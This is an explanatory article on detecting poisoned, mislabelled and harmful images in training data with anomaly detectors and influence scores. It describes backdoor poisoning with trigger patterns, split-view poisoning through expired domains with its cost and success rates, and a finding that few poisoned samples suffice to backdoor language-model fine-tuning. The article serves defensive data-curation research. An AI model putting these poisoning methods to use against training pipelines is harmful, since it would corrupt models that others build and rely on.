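# Using anomaly detectors to find harmful and poisoned images in training data

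## What makes a training image detrimental, poisoned or anomalous?

An anomaly detector, also called an outlier detector, is an algorithm that gives each item in a collection an outlier score, without labels marking which items are bad. The more an item differs from the rest, the higher its score. Banks use these algorithms to find unusual card payments, and factories use them to find unusual sensor readings. One widely used detector, Isolation Forest, splits the data at random with a set of trees and gives higher scores to items that take fewer splits to separate from the others.

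Anomaly detectors could also be useful to people who train image models. An image model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds it images, usually with a label ("husky") or a caption, measures how far off each prediction is, and adjusts the parameters to reduce this error, called the loss. The model therefore learns from whatever the images and labels contain, including wrong labels, images that somebody planted and images that nobody should have collected. If the bad images were also unusual, an anomaly detector could find them without being given examples of bad images. Whether they are unusual depends on what "bad" means, and people use the word for several properties that don't always occur together.

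### Four properties of an image

Take a collection of animal photographs from the web, on which someone wants to train a model to name the animal.

An image is *unusual* if it differs from most of the collection. A sharp, correctly labelled photograph of a white peacock is unusual among thousands of blue ones, but it is also useful, because a model trained without it may not learn that peacocks can be white.

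An image is *detrimental* if the model would perform better without it. Trainers commonly measure performance by the loss on a validation set, a set of trustworthy images kept out of training. A photograph of a wolf in the snow labeled "husky" is probably detrimental because the label is wrong, even though the picture itself looks like hundreds of others in the collection.

An image is *poisoned* if an attacker planted or altered it to change what the model learns. In a backdoor attack, the planted images teach the model to give the attacker's answer whenever it sees a chosen pattern, the trigger. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, distinguish dirty-label attacks, which tamper with both the image and its label, from clean-label attacks, which tamper with the image alone. A clean-label poison could be a photograph of a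 tabby, labelled "cat", with pixel changes too small to see. It looks ordinary, and it need not be detrimental either, because after a successful backdoor attack a model can still name animals in pictures without the trigger as well as before, so the validation loss barely changes.

An image has *harmful content* if it shows illegal, hateful or sexual material. A pornographic photograph with an accurate caption may well improve a model's ability to match pictures with words, and it may be one of many such images in an unfiltered web collection.

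The properties also combine, in every pairing:

| Image | What it combines |
|---|---|
| A lecture slide full of text, with the label "cat" | Unusual and detrimental |
| A dog with a small yellow square in the corner, which an attacker labelled "cat" so that the square will come to mean "cat" | Unusual and poisoned |
| A scanned page of racist propaganda with an accurate caption | Unusual and harmful |
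| One of several hundred ordinary dog photographs that an attacker uploaded as "cat" to spoil the model | Detrimental and poisoned |
| A sexual photograph, one of many, that the scraper filed under the name of a flower | Detrimental and harmful |
| A sexual photograph that an attacker put at the web address of a former product picture | Poisoned and harmful |

It takes different evidence to establish whether a training image is unusual, detrimental, planted or harmful in content. Comparing an image with the others shows whether it is unusual. Finding out whether it is detrimental requires retraining the model without it, or estimating the effect of removing it. Whether somebody planted it is a fact about the file's history, which may not be visible in the pixels. Whether its content is harmful is a judgement about the picture under some law or norm, and doesn't depend on the rest of the collection.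 An outlier score directly measures only how unusual an image is. Its correlation with the other three properties may hold in one dataset and fail in another.

### Why large collections need automatic checks

Image collections are now too large for anyone to check image by image. LAION-5B, a public collection used to train many image generators, holds 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Checking one image a second for eight hours every day, a person would need more than 550 years to get through it. The candidate pool of DataComp, a benchmark for data selection methods, holds 12.8 billion pairs. Company pools can be larger still. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on Meta's image model of that name, describes a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram images.

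Software already discards most of the web images collected for training. DINOv3's training set contains 1,689 million images, about a tenth of those collected. *MONET* (2026) describes an open collection that shrank from 2.9 billion pairs to 103.8 million after filtering for safety, duplicates and source websites. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a corpus of 161 million images selected from roughly 2 billion web images and a number of open datasets. Its pipeline uses a method from DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, which starts from trusted datasets and retrieves similar-looking images from the pool. This is the reverse of outlier detection, because it selects images close to known ones and leaves out the rest. A poisoned image that looks ordinary passes this filter as easily as a good one.

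Automatic checks also miss harmful images. LAION's pipeline attached safety scores to its images, but *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the researcher David Thiel found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B in 2023. LAION took the dataset down that December and reissued it in August 2024 without the links to the material he had detected.

LAION-5B and DataComp's pool are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker could exploit this. If a domain's owner stops paying for the name, anyone can buy it and choose which image later downloaders receive, while the caption in the list stays the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. They looked up the domains in ten datasets and found that for 60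 dollars an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, which hold about 400 million and 750 million images. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, 1,000 dollars would have been enough to control 0.1% of it, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the earliest domains had already lapsed.

A share this small is enough to do damage. The team trained a CLIP-type model, which learns to match pictures with captions, on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 of its images (0.00025% of the data) and leaving every caption unchanged. Attacks meant to change the model's classification of a chosen picture worked 60% of the time, and attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time. The researchers also bought some expired domains, served no pictures from them, and counted over 800 downloads in six months that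 an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had done this. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator whose server answered every request with an advertisement.

The obvious remedy is to check each image against a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of the file that changes if a single byte does. Six of the ten collections adopted the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended. However, a strict check also rejects images that websites have resized, re-encoded or replaced for innocent reasons. In LAION-400M, the team counted 175 million images that had visibly changed by April 2022, all of which a strict check would reject, yet they found nothing that looked malicious among the few thousand domains they sampled.

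The attack is still possible. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) documents a crawl that was still downloading DataComp's images from their web addresses in April 2026, and such a late download is safe only if the downloader checks each file against a fingerprint from the time of collection. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends little on the size of the dataset, at least for text. In fine-tuning experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the attack's success rate above 80%, whether the language model trained on 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. If the same holds for images, a detector may have to find a few hundred poisoned images among hundreds of millions.

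### Embeddings and gradients

Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparing images, because two photographs of the same dog taken from slightly different positions differ in nearly every pixel. Researchers therefore convert each image into a more informative list of numbers and run the detector on those lists. They mostly use one of two kinds of list.

An embedding is the list of numbers a trained network uses to represent an image. It is the output of one of the network's last layers, often around a thousand numbers long. Images with similar content get similar embeddings. Each image is then a point in a space with about a thousand dimensions, where dogs lie near dogs and the lecture slide lies far from everything else. The DINOv2 pipeline finds images that resemble its trusted ones by measuring the angle between their embeddings.

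The gradient of an image is the direction and size of the parameter change that the image's own training loss calls for. (Strictly, it points the way the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way.) It has one entry for every parameter of the model, so for a network with ten million parameters it is ten million numbers long. Unlike an embedding from an image-only network, it depends on the label. The simplest case is a classifier with two classes and a single layer, logistic regression, where the gradient is

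(p − y) · x

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the image, p is the probability the model assigns to class 1, and y is the label, 1 or 0. Let class 1 be "husky", and suppose the model gives the wolf photograph a 5% chance of being a husky. With the correct label, y = 0, the factor in front of x, p − y, is 0.05. With the wrong label, y = 1, it is −0.95. The wrong label makes the gradient 19 times as long and reverses its direction, but doesn't change x. A detector that uses only embeddings therefore can't detect the error, whereas one that uses gradients might.

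### The influence score

An influence score estimates, without retraining, how the model's loss would change if one training image were removed. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the idea from robust statistics to modern machine learning. The derivation assumes that training has reached the parameters that minimize the average loss over all n training images, where the images' gradients add up to zero.

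1. Take image j away. The remaining gradients no longer cancel. Their sum, divided by n, is −g_j/n, where g_j is the gradient of image j.
2. The parameters now have to move until the balance returns. How far they move depends on how sharply the loss curves, and the Hessian H, the table of the second derivatives of the average training loss, records this for every direction. In a steep valley a small move restores the balance, in a shallow one it takes a large move. To a first approximation the parameters shift by H⁻¹g_j/n.
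3. The shift changes the validation loss. If v is the gradient of the validation loss, the change is the product of v and the shift, entry by entry, added up.

Put together, removing image j changes the validation loss by roughly

(1/n) · vᵀH⁻¹g_j

Since n is the same for every image, it doesn't affect their ranking, and the influence score is vᵀH⁻¹g_j. **An image with a negative score is detrimental**, because removing it would lower the validation loss. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, with n = 100, v = 2, H = 4 and g_j = −6. The estimated change in validation loss from removing the image is 2 × (1/4) × (−6) / 100 = −0.03. Training on the image pushes the parameter up, which increases the validation loss, so the model is better off without it.

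Papers differ on the sign of the influence score. Koh and Liang report the effect of giving an image slightly more weight, so a positive score means the image is harmful. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) also treats positive scores as harmful. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the removal version given here, which has the opposite sign. All scores below follow the removal version, regardless of the original paper's convention.

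The Hessian is the hardest part of the formula to compute, because for ten million parameters it has a hundred trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by computing the product H⁻¹v once, with a procedure that only multiplies H by vectors, and then combining the result with each image's gradient. They also tested the formula without H. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they trained a logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s and scored the training images by their effect on one test image of a 7. Without H, every training 7 was scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful. When they included H, many of the harmful images were 7s that were correctly labelled but drawn so differently that they made the model less sure of the test image. So an image with nothing wrong with it can still be detrimental, at least for one prediction.

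*Enhancing Prediction Performance through Influence Measure*, by Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), raises an objection to using the score for cleaning. In a logistic regression with one parameter and positive inputs, the sign of an image's gradient depends only on its label, so all the images with negative scores belong to the same class, and a curator who removes them takes from that class alone. They consider this plainly wrong, because the other class may have damaging outliers too. The arithmetic is correct for each single removal, though. Problems arise when a curator removes many images at once, because the score estimates the effect of removing each one while all the others stay in place.

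### TracIn and self-influence

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, does away with the Hessian by following the training run itself. Each time training takes a step on image j, the parameters move by the learning rate times the image's gradient, in the direction that lowers the image's loss. To a first approximation, the validation loss falls by

learning rate × vᵀg_j

with both gradients taken at that moment. The sum of these products over training is the image's TracIn score. A positive total means that the steps on this image helped, and a negative one that they hurt, so the sign agrees with the influence score above. In practice people save the model at a few points and add up the products there. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, used five such checkpoints for one language model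 and compressed each gradient to 1,024 numbers.

TracIn takes less computation, but it can be worse at telling harmful images from helpful ones. In the example with the 1s and 7s, no pixel value is negative, so the product of two gradients is positive at every step whenever the labels agree. TracIn would therefore count every 7 as helpful, as the formula without H does. In a deep network the products are less predictable, and this failure may not occur.

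Self-influence is the influence of a training image on the model's loss on that same image. Substituting g_j for v gives g_jᵀH⁻¹g_j, which becomes the squared length of the image's gradient if H is left out. Self-influence requires no validation set, so it is useful when there is no clean data for comparison. Under the assumptions of the derivation, it can never be negative, so it doesn't show whether an image helps or hurts the model on other images. A high value means the model would do much worse on the image if it hadn't trained on it. This is true of the mislabeled wolf and may be just as true of the white peacock. Separate experiments address whether unusual gradients can replace influence scores.

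### How reliable the estimates are

The estimates are good for simple models. Koh and Liang took the 500 MNIST images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit, retrained a logistic regression without each of them in turn, and found that the predicted and actual changes matched closely. Deep networks violate the assumptions behind the formula. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the main problems are that a neural network's loss surface often curves downwards or lies flat in some directions, training usually stops before reaching the lowest point, and the usual fixes to H change what the score estimates.

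The size of the resulting error became clearer when Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, trained a small network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They then removed random sets of 1% of the images, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. Predictions from existing methods had a correlation of about 0.25 with the actual losses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Their own method, which computes the derivative of the final loss through every step of training, reached 0.96.

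MAGIC is precise, but it needs a separate backward pass through the whole training run for each prediction one wants to explain (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*). The same paper shows that a single pass can handle any weighted sum of predictions. The average validation loss is such a sum, so a curator who only wants to know which images hurt performance overall could use one pass, which takes about as much compute as training the model once more.

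Even an exact answer holds for only one training run, because MAGIC fixes the starting parameters and the order of the images. Changing either gives a different model, even on the same data. Vary and colleagues measured this variation by training ResNet-9 40 times on each of 300 random halves of CIFAR-10. For a typical test image, the variance between runs on the same half was 3.43 times the variance from changing the half. If swapping thousands of images matters less than the randomness of training, the effect of a single image will usually be too small to detect. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, exchanging only the order of two images of the same class, and the influence score of one of them changed greatly.

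Assuming the wrong optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, adds further error. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines a relative of TracIn that also follows the training run but accounts for curvature. Like TracIn, it assumes plain gradient descent, while most modern models train with AdamW. For a small network on MNIST, its correlation with the true effect of leaving an image out of one update ranged from 0.015 to 0.526, depending on the learning rate. The correlation for a version that matched AdamW ranged from 0.090 to 0.791 and was highest at the lowest learning rate.

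So influence scores for deep networks are rough, and they are more reliable in some training setups than in others. Experimenters often check an anomaly detector's ranking against these scores, but agreement is weaker evidence that the detector works than a gain in accuracy after removing the flagged images and retraining the model.

### How to measure a ranking

Influence scores and outlier scores both put the images in order, with the most suspicious at the top. When an experimenter knows which images are bad, having planted them or checked them by hand, three measures show how well the order works. Suppose a detector ranks ten images, three of them bad:

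| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | bad | good | bad | good | good | bad | good | good | good | good |

*Precision at k* is the share of bad images among the top k. Two of the top three here are bad, so precision at 3 is 0.67. Precision at 5 is 2/5, or 0.40.

*Average precision* covers the whole list. It is the mean of the precision at the rank of each bad image, here 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which gives 0.72. A random order would score close to the share of bad images in the data, here 0.3, although it would tend to score somewhat higher in such a short list.

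*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the fraction of pairs of one bad and one good image in which the bad image ranks higher. Here that is true of 17 of the 3 × 7 = 21 pairs, so AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. A random order scores 0.5 on average, however few bad images there are.

AUROC and average precision can differ widely when bad images are rare. Suppose a training set of 100,000 images contains 100 poisoned ones, and a detector ranks 1,000 harmless but unusual images first and all the poisoned images straight after. Its AUROC is 0.99, since each poisoned image still ranks above nearly all the good ones, but its average precision is only about 0.05 and its precision at 100 is zero. The practical value of the ranking depends on the trimming budget, which is the share of the training set that the curator is willing to remove as suspect. A budget of 1.1% removes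 every poisoned image along with 1,000 good ones, while a budget of 1% removes only the 1,000 good ones.

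## How does an Isolation Forest decide that an image is unusual?

Most anomaly detectors build a description of normal data and flag whatever fits it badly. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) instead relies on anomalies being few and having values far from the rest of the data. If a program repeatedly cuts a dataset at random places, such a point is soon separated from the others, while a point in a crowd still has neighbours after many cuts. The outlier score is based on the number of cuts needed to isolate a point.

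### Building the trees

An Isolation Forest takes as input a table with one row for each image and one column for each coordinate, which is one of the numbers in the image's embedding or gradient.

1. Draw a random subsample of the images.
2. Pick one coordinate at random, then pick a random value between the lowest and the highest that the subsample contains in that coordinate.
3. Put the images below this value in one group and the rest in another.
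4. Cut each group again in the same way, with a new random coordinate and value. Stop when a group has only one image left, when all its images are identical, or when the tree reaches a height limit.
5. Repeat the procedure with new subsamples to get many trees.
6. Pass every image in the collection down every tree, and count the cuts it meets before it reaches a final group. This count is its path length.

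*Anomaly Detection*, a set of lecture slides by Hîji from the University of Bucharest, lists the usual settings as 256 images per tree, 100 trees and a height limit of 8. If every cut halved its group, eight rounds of cuts would separate all 256 images. Random cuts are less even, so many ordinary images still share a group when the tree stops. This does no harm, because only the short paths matter for finding outliers.

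For example, nine images have evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 on a single coordinate, and a tenth has the value 10. The first cut falls at a random place between 0 and 10, so 90% of the time it falls between 1 and 10 and isolates the tenth image, giving it a path of one cut.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact average path length for data with one coordinate. It is a sum over the gaps between neighbouring values, where each gap contributes its width divided by the distance from the image to the gap's far end. This fraction is the probability that one of the cuts on the image's path falls in that gap.

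The image at 10 takes 1.1 cuts on average to isolate, because the wide gap contributes 9/9 = 1 and the eight narrow gaps contribute about 0.1 together. The image at 0.5 takes 5.1 cuts, because the four narrow gaps on each side contribute 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 and the wide gap contributes 9/9.5 = 0.95. The images at 0 and 1 take about 3.6 and 3.7 cuts, so an Isolation Forest also gives somewhat higher scores to images at the edge of the normal range than to those in the middle.

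### From path length to score

The outlier score of an image x is

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

where E[h(x)] is the image's path length averaged over all trees, n is the size of the subsample, and

c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n

H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, which is close to ln(i) + 0.577 for large i. The term c(n) is the average length of an unsuccessful search in a random binary tree with n entries. Such a search follows the same kind of path as an image in an isolation tree, so c(n) serves as the typical path length. Dividing by c(n) makes scores from subsamples of different sizes comparable.

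With ten images, c(10) is 3.86, so the image at 10 scores 0.82 and the image at 0.5 scores 0.40. With the usual 256 images, c(256) is about 10.24, and the scores come out like this:

| Average path length | Score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10.24 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.39 |

Paths can be longer than the height limit because the program adds a correction when an image ends up in a group of several. In the pseudocode in *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018), this correction is c(size of the group), an estimate of the number of cuts still needed. An image that shares its group with 29 others after eight cuts gets a path length of 8 + c(30), or about 14.

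A score of 0.71 means that the image was easy to isolate, not that it has a 71% chance of being bad. The scores only rank the images, so the curator has to choose the cut-off separately.

Scoring an image takes at most 800 comparisons (8 cuts in each of 100 trees), however large the collection is. A hundred trees of 256 images contain at most 25,600 different images, so in a collection of a million, more than 97% of the images are in none of the trees. Most outliers are therefore scored by trees that were built without them. In the example with ten images, suppose the subsample contains only the nine ordinary ones. All cuts now fall between 0 and 1, so the image at 10 always follows the same branch as the image at 1. It gets the same path length, 2.7 cuts on average, and its score drops from 0.82 to 0.60. It still ranks at the top, but tied with the ordinary image at 1. In a large collection,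 an image therefore stands out mainly if it is at or beyond the edge of the range in many coordinates.

### When few coordinates matter

An Isolation Forest randomly chooses which of an embedding's thousand or so coordinates to use for each cut. If a bad image differs from the others in only one of 1,000 coordinates, the chance that at least one of eight cuts on its path through a tree uses that coordinate is 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%. In 45% of forests with 100 trees, no cut on the image's path in any tree uses it. Even if one tree isolated the image with its first cut, the average path length would fall from 10.24 to 10.15 and the score would rise from 0.500 to 0.503, a smaller change than the random variation from one forest to the next.

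The problem is less severe if the image is odd in many coordinates at once. With 100 odd coordinates out of 1,000, 57% of trees use at least one of them. An Isolation Forest's usefulness on embeddings therefore depends on how widely the network spreads the relevant information across coordinates, which the curator usually doesn't know.

Detectors that measure distances have the same difficulty. *High Dimensional Outlier Detection Survey* attributes it to the many dimensions with ordinary noise, which dilute the effect of an unusual value on the distance. For example, suppose images have 1,000 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and one image is shifted by 5 in a single coordinate. The shift would be obvious to anyone looking at that coordinate alone. But the squared distance between two ordinary images averages 2,000 and varies by about 90 from pair to pair, and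 the shift raises that average by only 25.

A simple remedy is to discard some coordinates before building the trees, for example by keeping only those with the highest kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few values lie far from the rest. Other researchers have changed how the trees split the data.

### Oblique cuts and random networks

Every cut in a standard Isolation Forest uses one coordinate, so in two dimensions all cuts are horizontal or vertical. Hariri and colleagues showed the effect on data with two clusters, one around (0, 10) and one around (10, 0). The cuts that pass through the clusters also extend across the empty corners at (0, 0) and (10, 10). These corners get many cuts and low outlier scores, as if they contained clusters, so the forest can miss an anomaly there.

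Extended Isolation Forest cuts in random directions. Each cut uses a random direction v and a random point p within the range of the current group, and sends an image x to the left if (x − p) · v ≤ 0. The researchers built forests from 2,000 points, then added 200 anomalies and scored all the points. For the two clusters, AUROC rose from 0.869 with the standard Isolation Forest to 0.999 with the extended one, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision, rose from 0.303 to 0.997. The gain was smaller for points along a wave-shaped curve, where AUROC rose from 0.809 to 0.924.

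*Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) describes oblique cuts as particularly effective for high-dimensional data with complex dependencies between features. This is plausible for images that are odd in a combination of coordinates, but oblique cuts do little for an image that is odd in one coordinate out of 1,000. A random direction mixes all the coordinates, each with a weight of about 0.03, so the shift of 5 standard deviations becomes about 0.16 along the direction of the cut. The odd coordinate now influences every cut instead of almost none, but too weakly to isolate the image. As the number of dimensions grows, the random point p also more often produces a cut that misses the data and leaves one side empty. Hîji's slides present a later variant, Generalized Isolation Forest, that avoids this by choosing the cut between the lowest and highest positions of the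 group's points along the random direction.

Oblique cuts are still straight, so if normal points form a ring and the anomalies lie inside it, no single cut separates them. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) first passes the data through many small neural networks with random, untrained parameters. Each network bends the space differently, and in some of the resulting spaces the points from inside the ring lie near an edge, where ordinary one-coordinate cuts can isolate them. Deep Isolation Forest also uses each point's distance from each cut, which the standard version ignores.

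Xu and colleagues found clear improvements on tables, graphs and time series, but it is less clear that image embeddings benefit. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) argue in *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* that an embedding already arranges images by meaning, and that another random transformation may distort this arrangement. The random networks also mix all coordinates, so they dilute a single unusual coordinate much as random directions do.

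### When bad images come in groups

An Isolation Forest finds points that are easy to separate from all other points. If many bad images resemble one another, each has close neighbours and takes more cuts to isolate. This effect is called masking.

A group of similar bad images gets lower anomaly scores when it makes up a larger share of the data. If the group is 0.3% of the collection, a subsample of 256 images contains about one member on average (0.77). At 5%, it contains about thirteen. Suppose it takes four cuts to separate the group from the normal images. If the subsample contains only one member, that image is now isolated and scores 0.76. Thirteen members still have to be separated from each other, which takes about c(13) = 4.4 more cuts and lowers their score to 0.57. Ordinary images at the edge of the normal range can score about as high.

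Subsampling limits masking for small groups. In a collection of 100,000 images, a group of 0.3% has 300 members. A tree built from the whole collection would need about 10.6 more cuts to separate one of them from the other 299, which is more than the typical path length in a tree of 256 images. A larger subsample can therefore make the detector worse. A smaller one also has a drawback, because more trees then contain no member of the group.

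### Other detectors

The simplest alternative is the *k-nearest-neighbour distance*, which scores an image by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour or by its average distance to the k nearest, where *k* is a small number such as 5. *Text-ADBench* (2025), a benchmark for text embeddings, uses the distance to the k-th neighbour. With k = 5, six near copies of a bad image can all get low scores, because each has five neighbours at almost no distance. An Isolation Forest is less prone to this because it would hardly ever draw two of the six into one subsample of a large collection.

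The k-nearest-neighbour distance is better than an Isolation Forest at finding an image that lies between two groups of normal ones. An Isolation Forest can separate an image at the edge of the data with one cut, but an image in the middle needs at least one cut on each side. Zheng and colleagues conclude that Isolation Forest is less sensitive to anomalies in the middle. By their formula, an image at 5, between five images from 0 to 1 and five from 9 to 10, takes 2.4 cuts on average to isolate, compared with 3.4 for the outermost images. It still ranks as the most unusual, but by a much smaller margin than the image at 10 in the earlier example.

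The *local outlier factor* divides the density around an image's neighbours by the density around the image itself. Suppose two images are each 0.5 away from their nearest neighbours, but the first image's neighbours are 0.1 apart from each other and the second's are 0.5 apart. Both images have a k-nearest-neighbour distance of 0.5, but the local outlier factor is about 5 for the first and about 1 for the second. This helps when one kind of image varies much more than another.

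A *one-class SVM* (support vector machine) draws a boundary, which can be curved, around most of the data and scores images by how far outside it they lie. The curator decides in advance roughly what share of the images may fall outside. The method is slow on large collections. *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the one-class SVM's computing time as proportional to n³ for n images, and the local outlier factor's as proportional to n². Ten times as many images would therefore take the one-class SVM a thousand times as long and the local outlier factor a hundred times as long.

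*HBOS*, the histogram-based outlier score, makes a histogram of each coordinate and adds up the negative logarithms of the heights of the bars an image falls in, so an image gets a high score if its values fall where the bars are low. *ECOD* (empirical-cumulative-distribution-based outlier detection) replaces the histogram with a count of how many images have a more extreme value. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) describes it as giving higher scores to points in the extreme tails of a feature's distribution. If only one image in 1,000 has a higher value in some coordinate, that coordinate adds −ln(0.001) = 6.9 to the total. Both methods are fast and have little or nothing to tune, but they look at each coordinate separately, so they miss an image whose values in two coordinates are each common but hardly ever occur together. One extreme value also has little effect on the total when there are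 many coordinates. Over 1,000 independent coordinates, the logarithms for one tail add up to about 1,000 for an ordinary image, with a standard deviation of about 32, so an extra 6.9 makes little difference.

A *norm threshold* flags images whose vectors are unusually long, meaning the sum of the squared entries is large. For gradients, this is the same as ranking by self-influence without the Hessian. For embeddings, it works only if the curator hasn't rescaled them all to length 1, which curators often do before measuring distances.

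### Results on image embeddings

Researchers often compare anomaly detectors on ADBench, a 2022 benchmark of 57 datasets that covers tables, images and text. It turns ordinary image collections into tests for these detectors. In its CIFAR-10 tests, one class is treated as normal, and 5% of the images are anomalies drawn from the other nine classes. The detector gets the mixture without labels.

In November 2026, Pasarkar and Dieng ran twelve detectors, including one of their own, on ADBench's image and text embeddings. Their detector builds on the Vendi score, a measure of how diverse a collection is, and gives an image a high outlier score if removing it would make the collection less diverse. The table gives the AUROC of five of the twelve on the image datasets, each with embeddings from two networks, ResNet18 and the newer ViT.

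| Dataset | Network | Isolation Forest | Deep Isolation Forest | k-nearest neighbour | Local outlier factor | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | ResNet18 | 0.627 | 0.684 | 0.740 | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| | ViT | 0.876 | 0.860 | 0.855 | 0.519 | 0.941 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | ResNet18 | 0.831 | 0.868 | 0.858 | 0.605 | 0.911 |
| | ViT | 0.890 | 0.856 | 0.860 | 0.519 | 0.930 |
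| MNIST-C (digits, some with noise or blur) | ResNet18 | 0.734 | 0.744 | 0.763 | 0.628 | 0.793 |
| | ViT | 0.720 | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.739 |
| MVTec-AD (factory goods, some with defects) | ResNet18 | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.797 | 0.763 | 0.799 |
| | ViT | 0.808 | 0.795 | 0.875 | 0.842 | 0.896 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet18 | 0.576 | 0.615 | 0.662 | 0.638 | 0.657 |
| | ViT | 0.530 | 0.524 | 0.584 | 0.577 | 0.579 |

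Across images and text combined, Isolation Forest had an average rank of 9.20 out of 12, and only two detectors did worse. The k-nearest-neighbour distance had an average rank of 4.05, and Deep Isolation Forest, at 8.55, was hardly better than the original. Isolation Forest's average rank improved only to 8.80 when Pasarkar and Dieng tuned each competing detector on the test data itself.

On images alone, Isolation Forest's average rank improves from 10.6 with ResNet18 embeddings to 6.8 with ViT embeddings. With ViT, it beats the k-nearest-neighbour distance on three of the five datasets. On CIFAR-10, switching from ResNet18 to ViT raised its AUROC from 0.627 to 0.876, whereas keeping ResNet18 and switching to the best of the twelve detectors would have raised it only to 0.751. On SVHN, though, every detector in the table did worse with ViT embeddings.

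The results look worse when measured by average precision than by AUROC. On CIFAR-10 with ViT embeddings, Isolation Forest reached 0.360 and the Vendi detector 0.659, compared with about 0.05 for a random order. With ResNet18, Isolation Forest reached only 0.088, so most of the images it ranked as most unusual were normal.

ADBench's image tests are more like finding off-topic images than finding mislabelled ones, whose embeddings look normal. Most of the tests also have a single normal class, while a web collection has thousands of kinds of normal image.

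A second experiment by Pasarkar and Dieng is closer to a real collection. They took 25,000 normal images from 25 classes of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and added varying shares of anomalies from 25 other classes. They also ran the test with 100,000 normal images and 20% anomalies. Because the anomalies came from a limited number of classes, they formed groups, which can cause errors in detectors that rely on local density. The Vendi detector ranked best throughout.

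The Vendi detector has its own form of masking. In a simplified model where each group lies in its own set of dimensions, a group's members score higher when the group's share of the data divided by its internal diversity is lower. A group of near copies that makes up 5% of the data has a diversity of about 1, so its ratio is about 0.05. An ordinary class that makes up 50% of the data and has a diversity of 50 has a ratio of 0.01, so the detector would score the ordinary images higher than the copies.

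A few confirmed anomalies can help more than a better unsupervised detector. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports over 700,000 experiments with 36 algorithms on 61 datasets, most of them from ADBench. On image embeddings, the best detector reached an average precision of 0.520 with labels for 1% of the anomalies (a handful of images per dataset) and 0.694 with labels for 10%. Which detectors performed best also depended on the pretrained network.

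## Can outliers among gradients stand in for influence scores?

Most of the computation in an influence score goes into the Hessian, while the image's own gradient takes a single backward pass through the network. *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving out both the Hessian and the validation set. The method runs an anomaly detector on the gradients of the training images, removes the outliers and retrains. If the outliers are the detrimental images, a curator can find them with less computation than influence scores require.

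### The argument and the method

In the influence score, vᵀH⁻¹g_j, the first two factors are the same for every training image, so only the gradient g_j can make one image detrimental and another helpful. Chhabra and colleagues also observe that most training images help a converged model and a much smaller group hurts it. They consider this clear because training minimizes the average loss over all the images. They therefore hypothesize that some anomaly detector can find the detrimental images from their gradients, without specifying which detector.

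The method has six steps:

1. Train the model on the whole training set.
2. Compute the gradient of each training image's loss at the final parameters, usually for the last layer only.
3. If the gradients are very long, shorten them with a sparse random projection. Each new number is the sum of a small random selection of the old ones, with random signs, and the distances between gradients stay roughly the same.
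4. Give each gradient an outlier score, either with an Isolation Forest or by its length. The length is the sum of the absolute entries (the L1 norm) or the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm).
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, up to the trimming budget, which is 5% in the main experiments.
6. Retrain the model on the rest.

They chose Isolation Forest because it is fast, needs little memory and can find outliers that no straight line separates from the rest. They also expected its random subsamples to help it find a suitable subspace.

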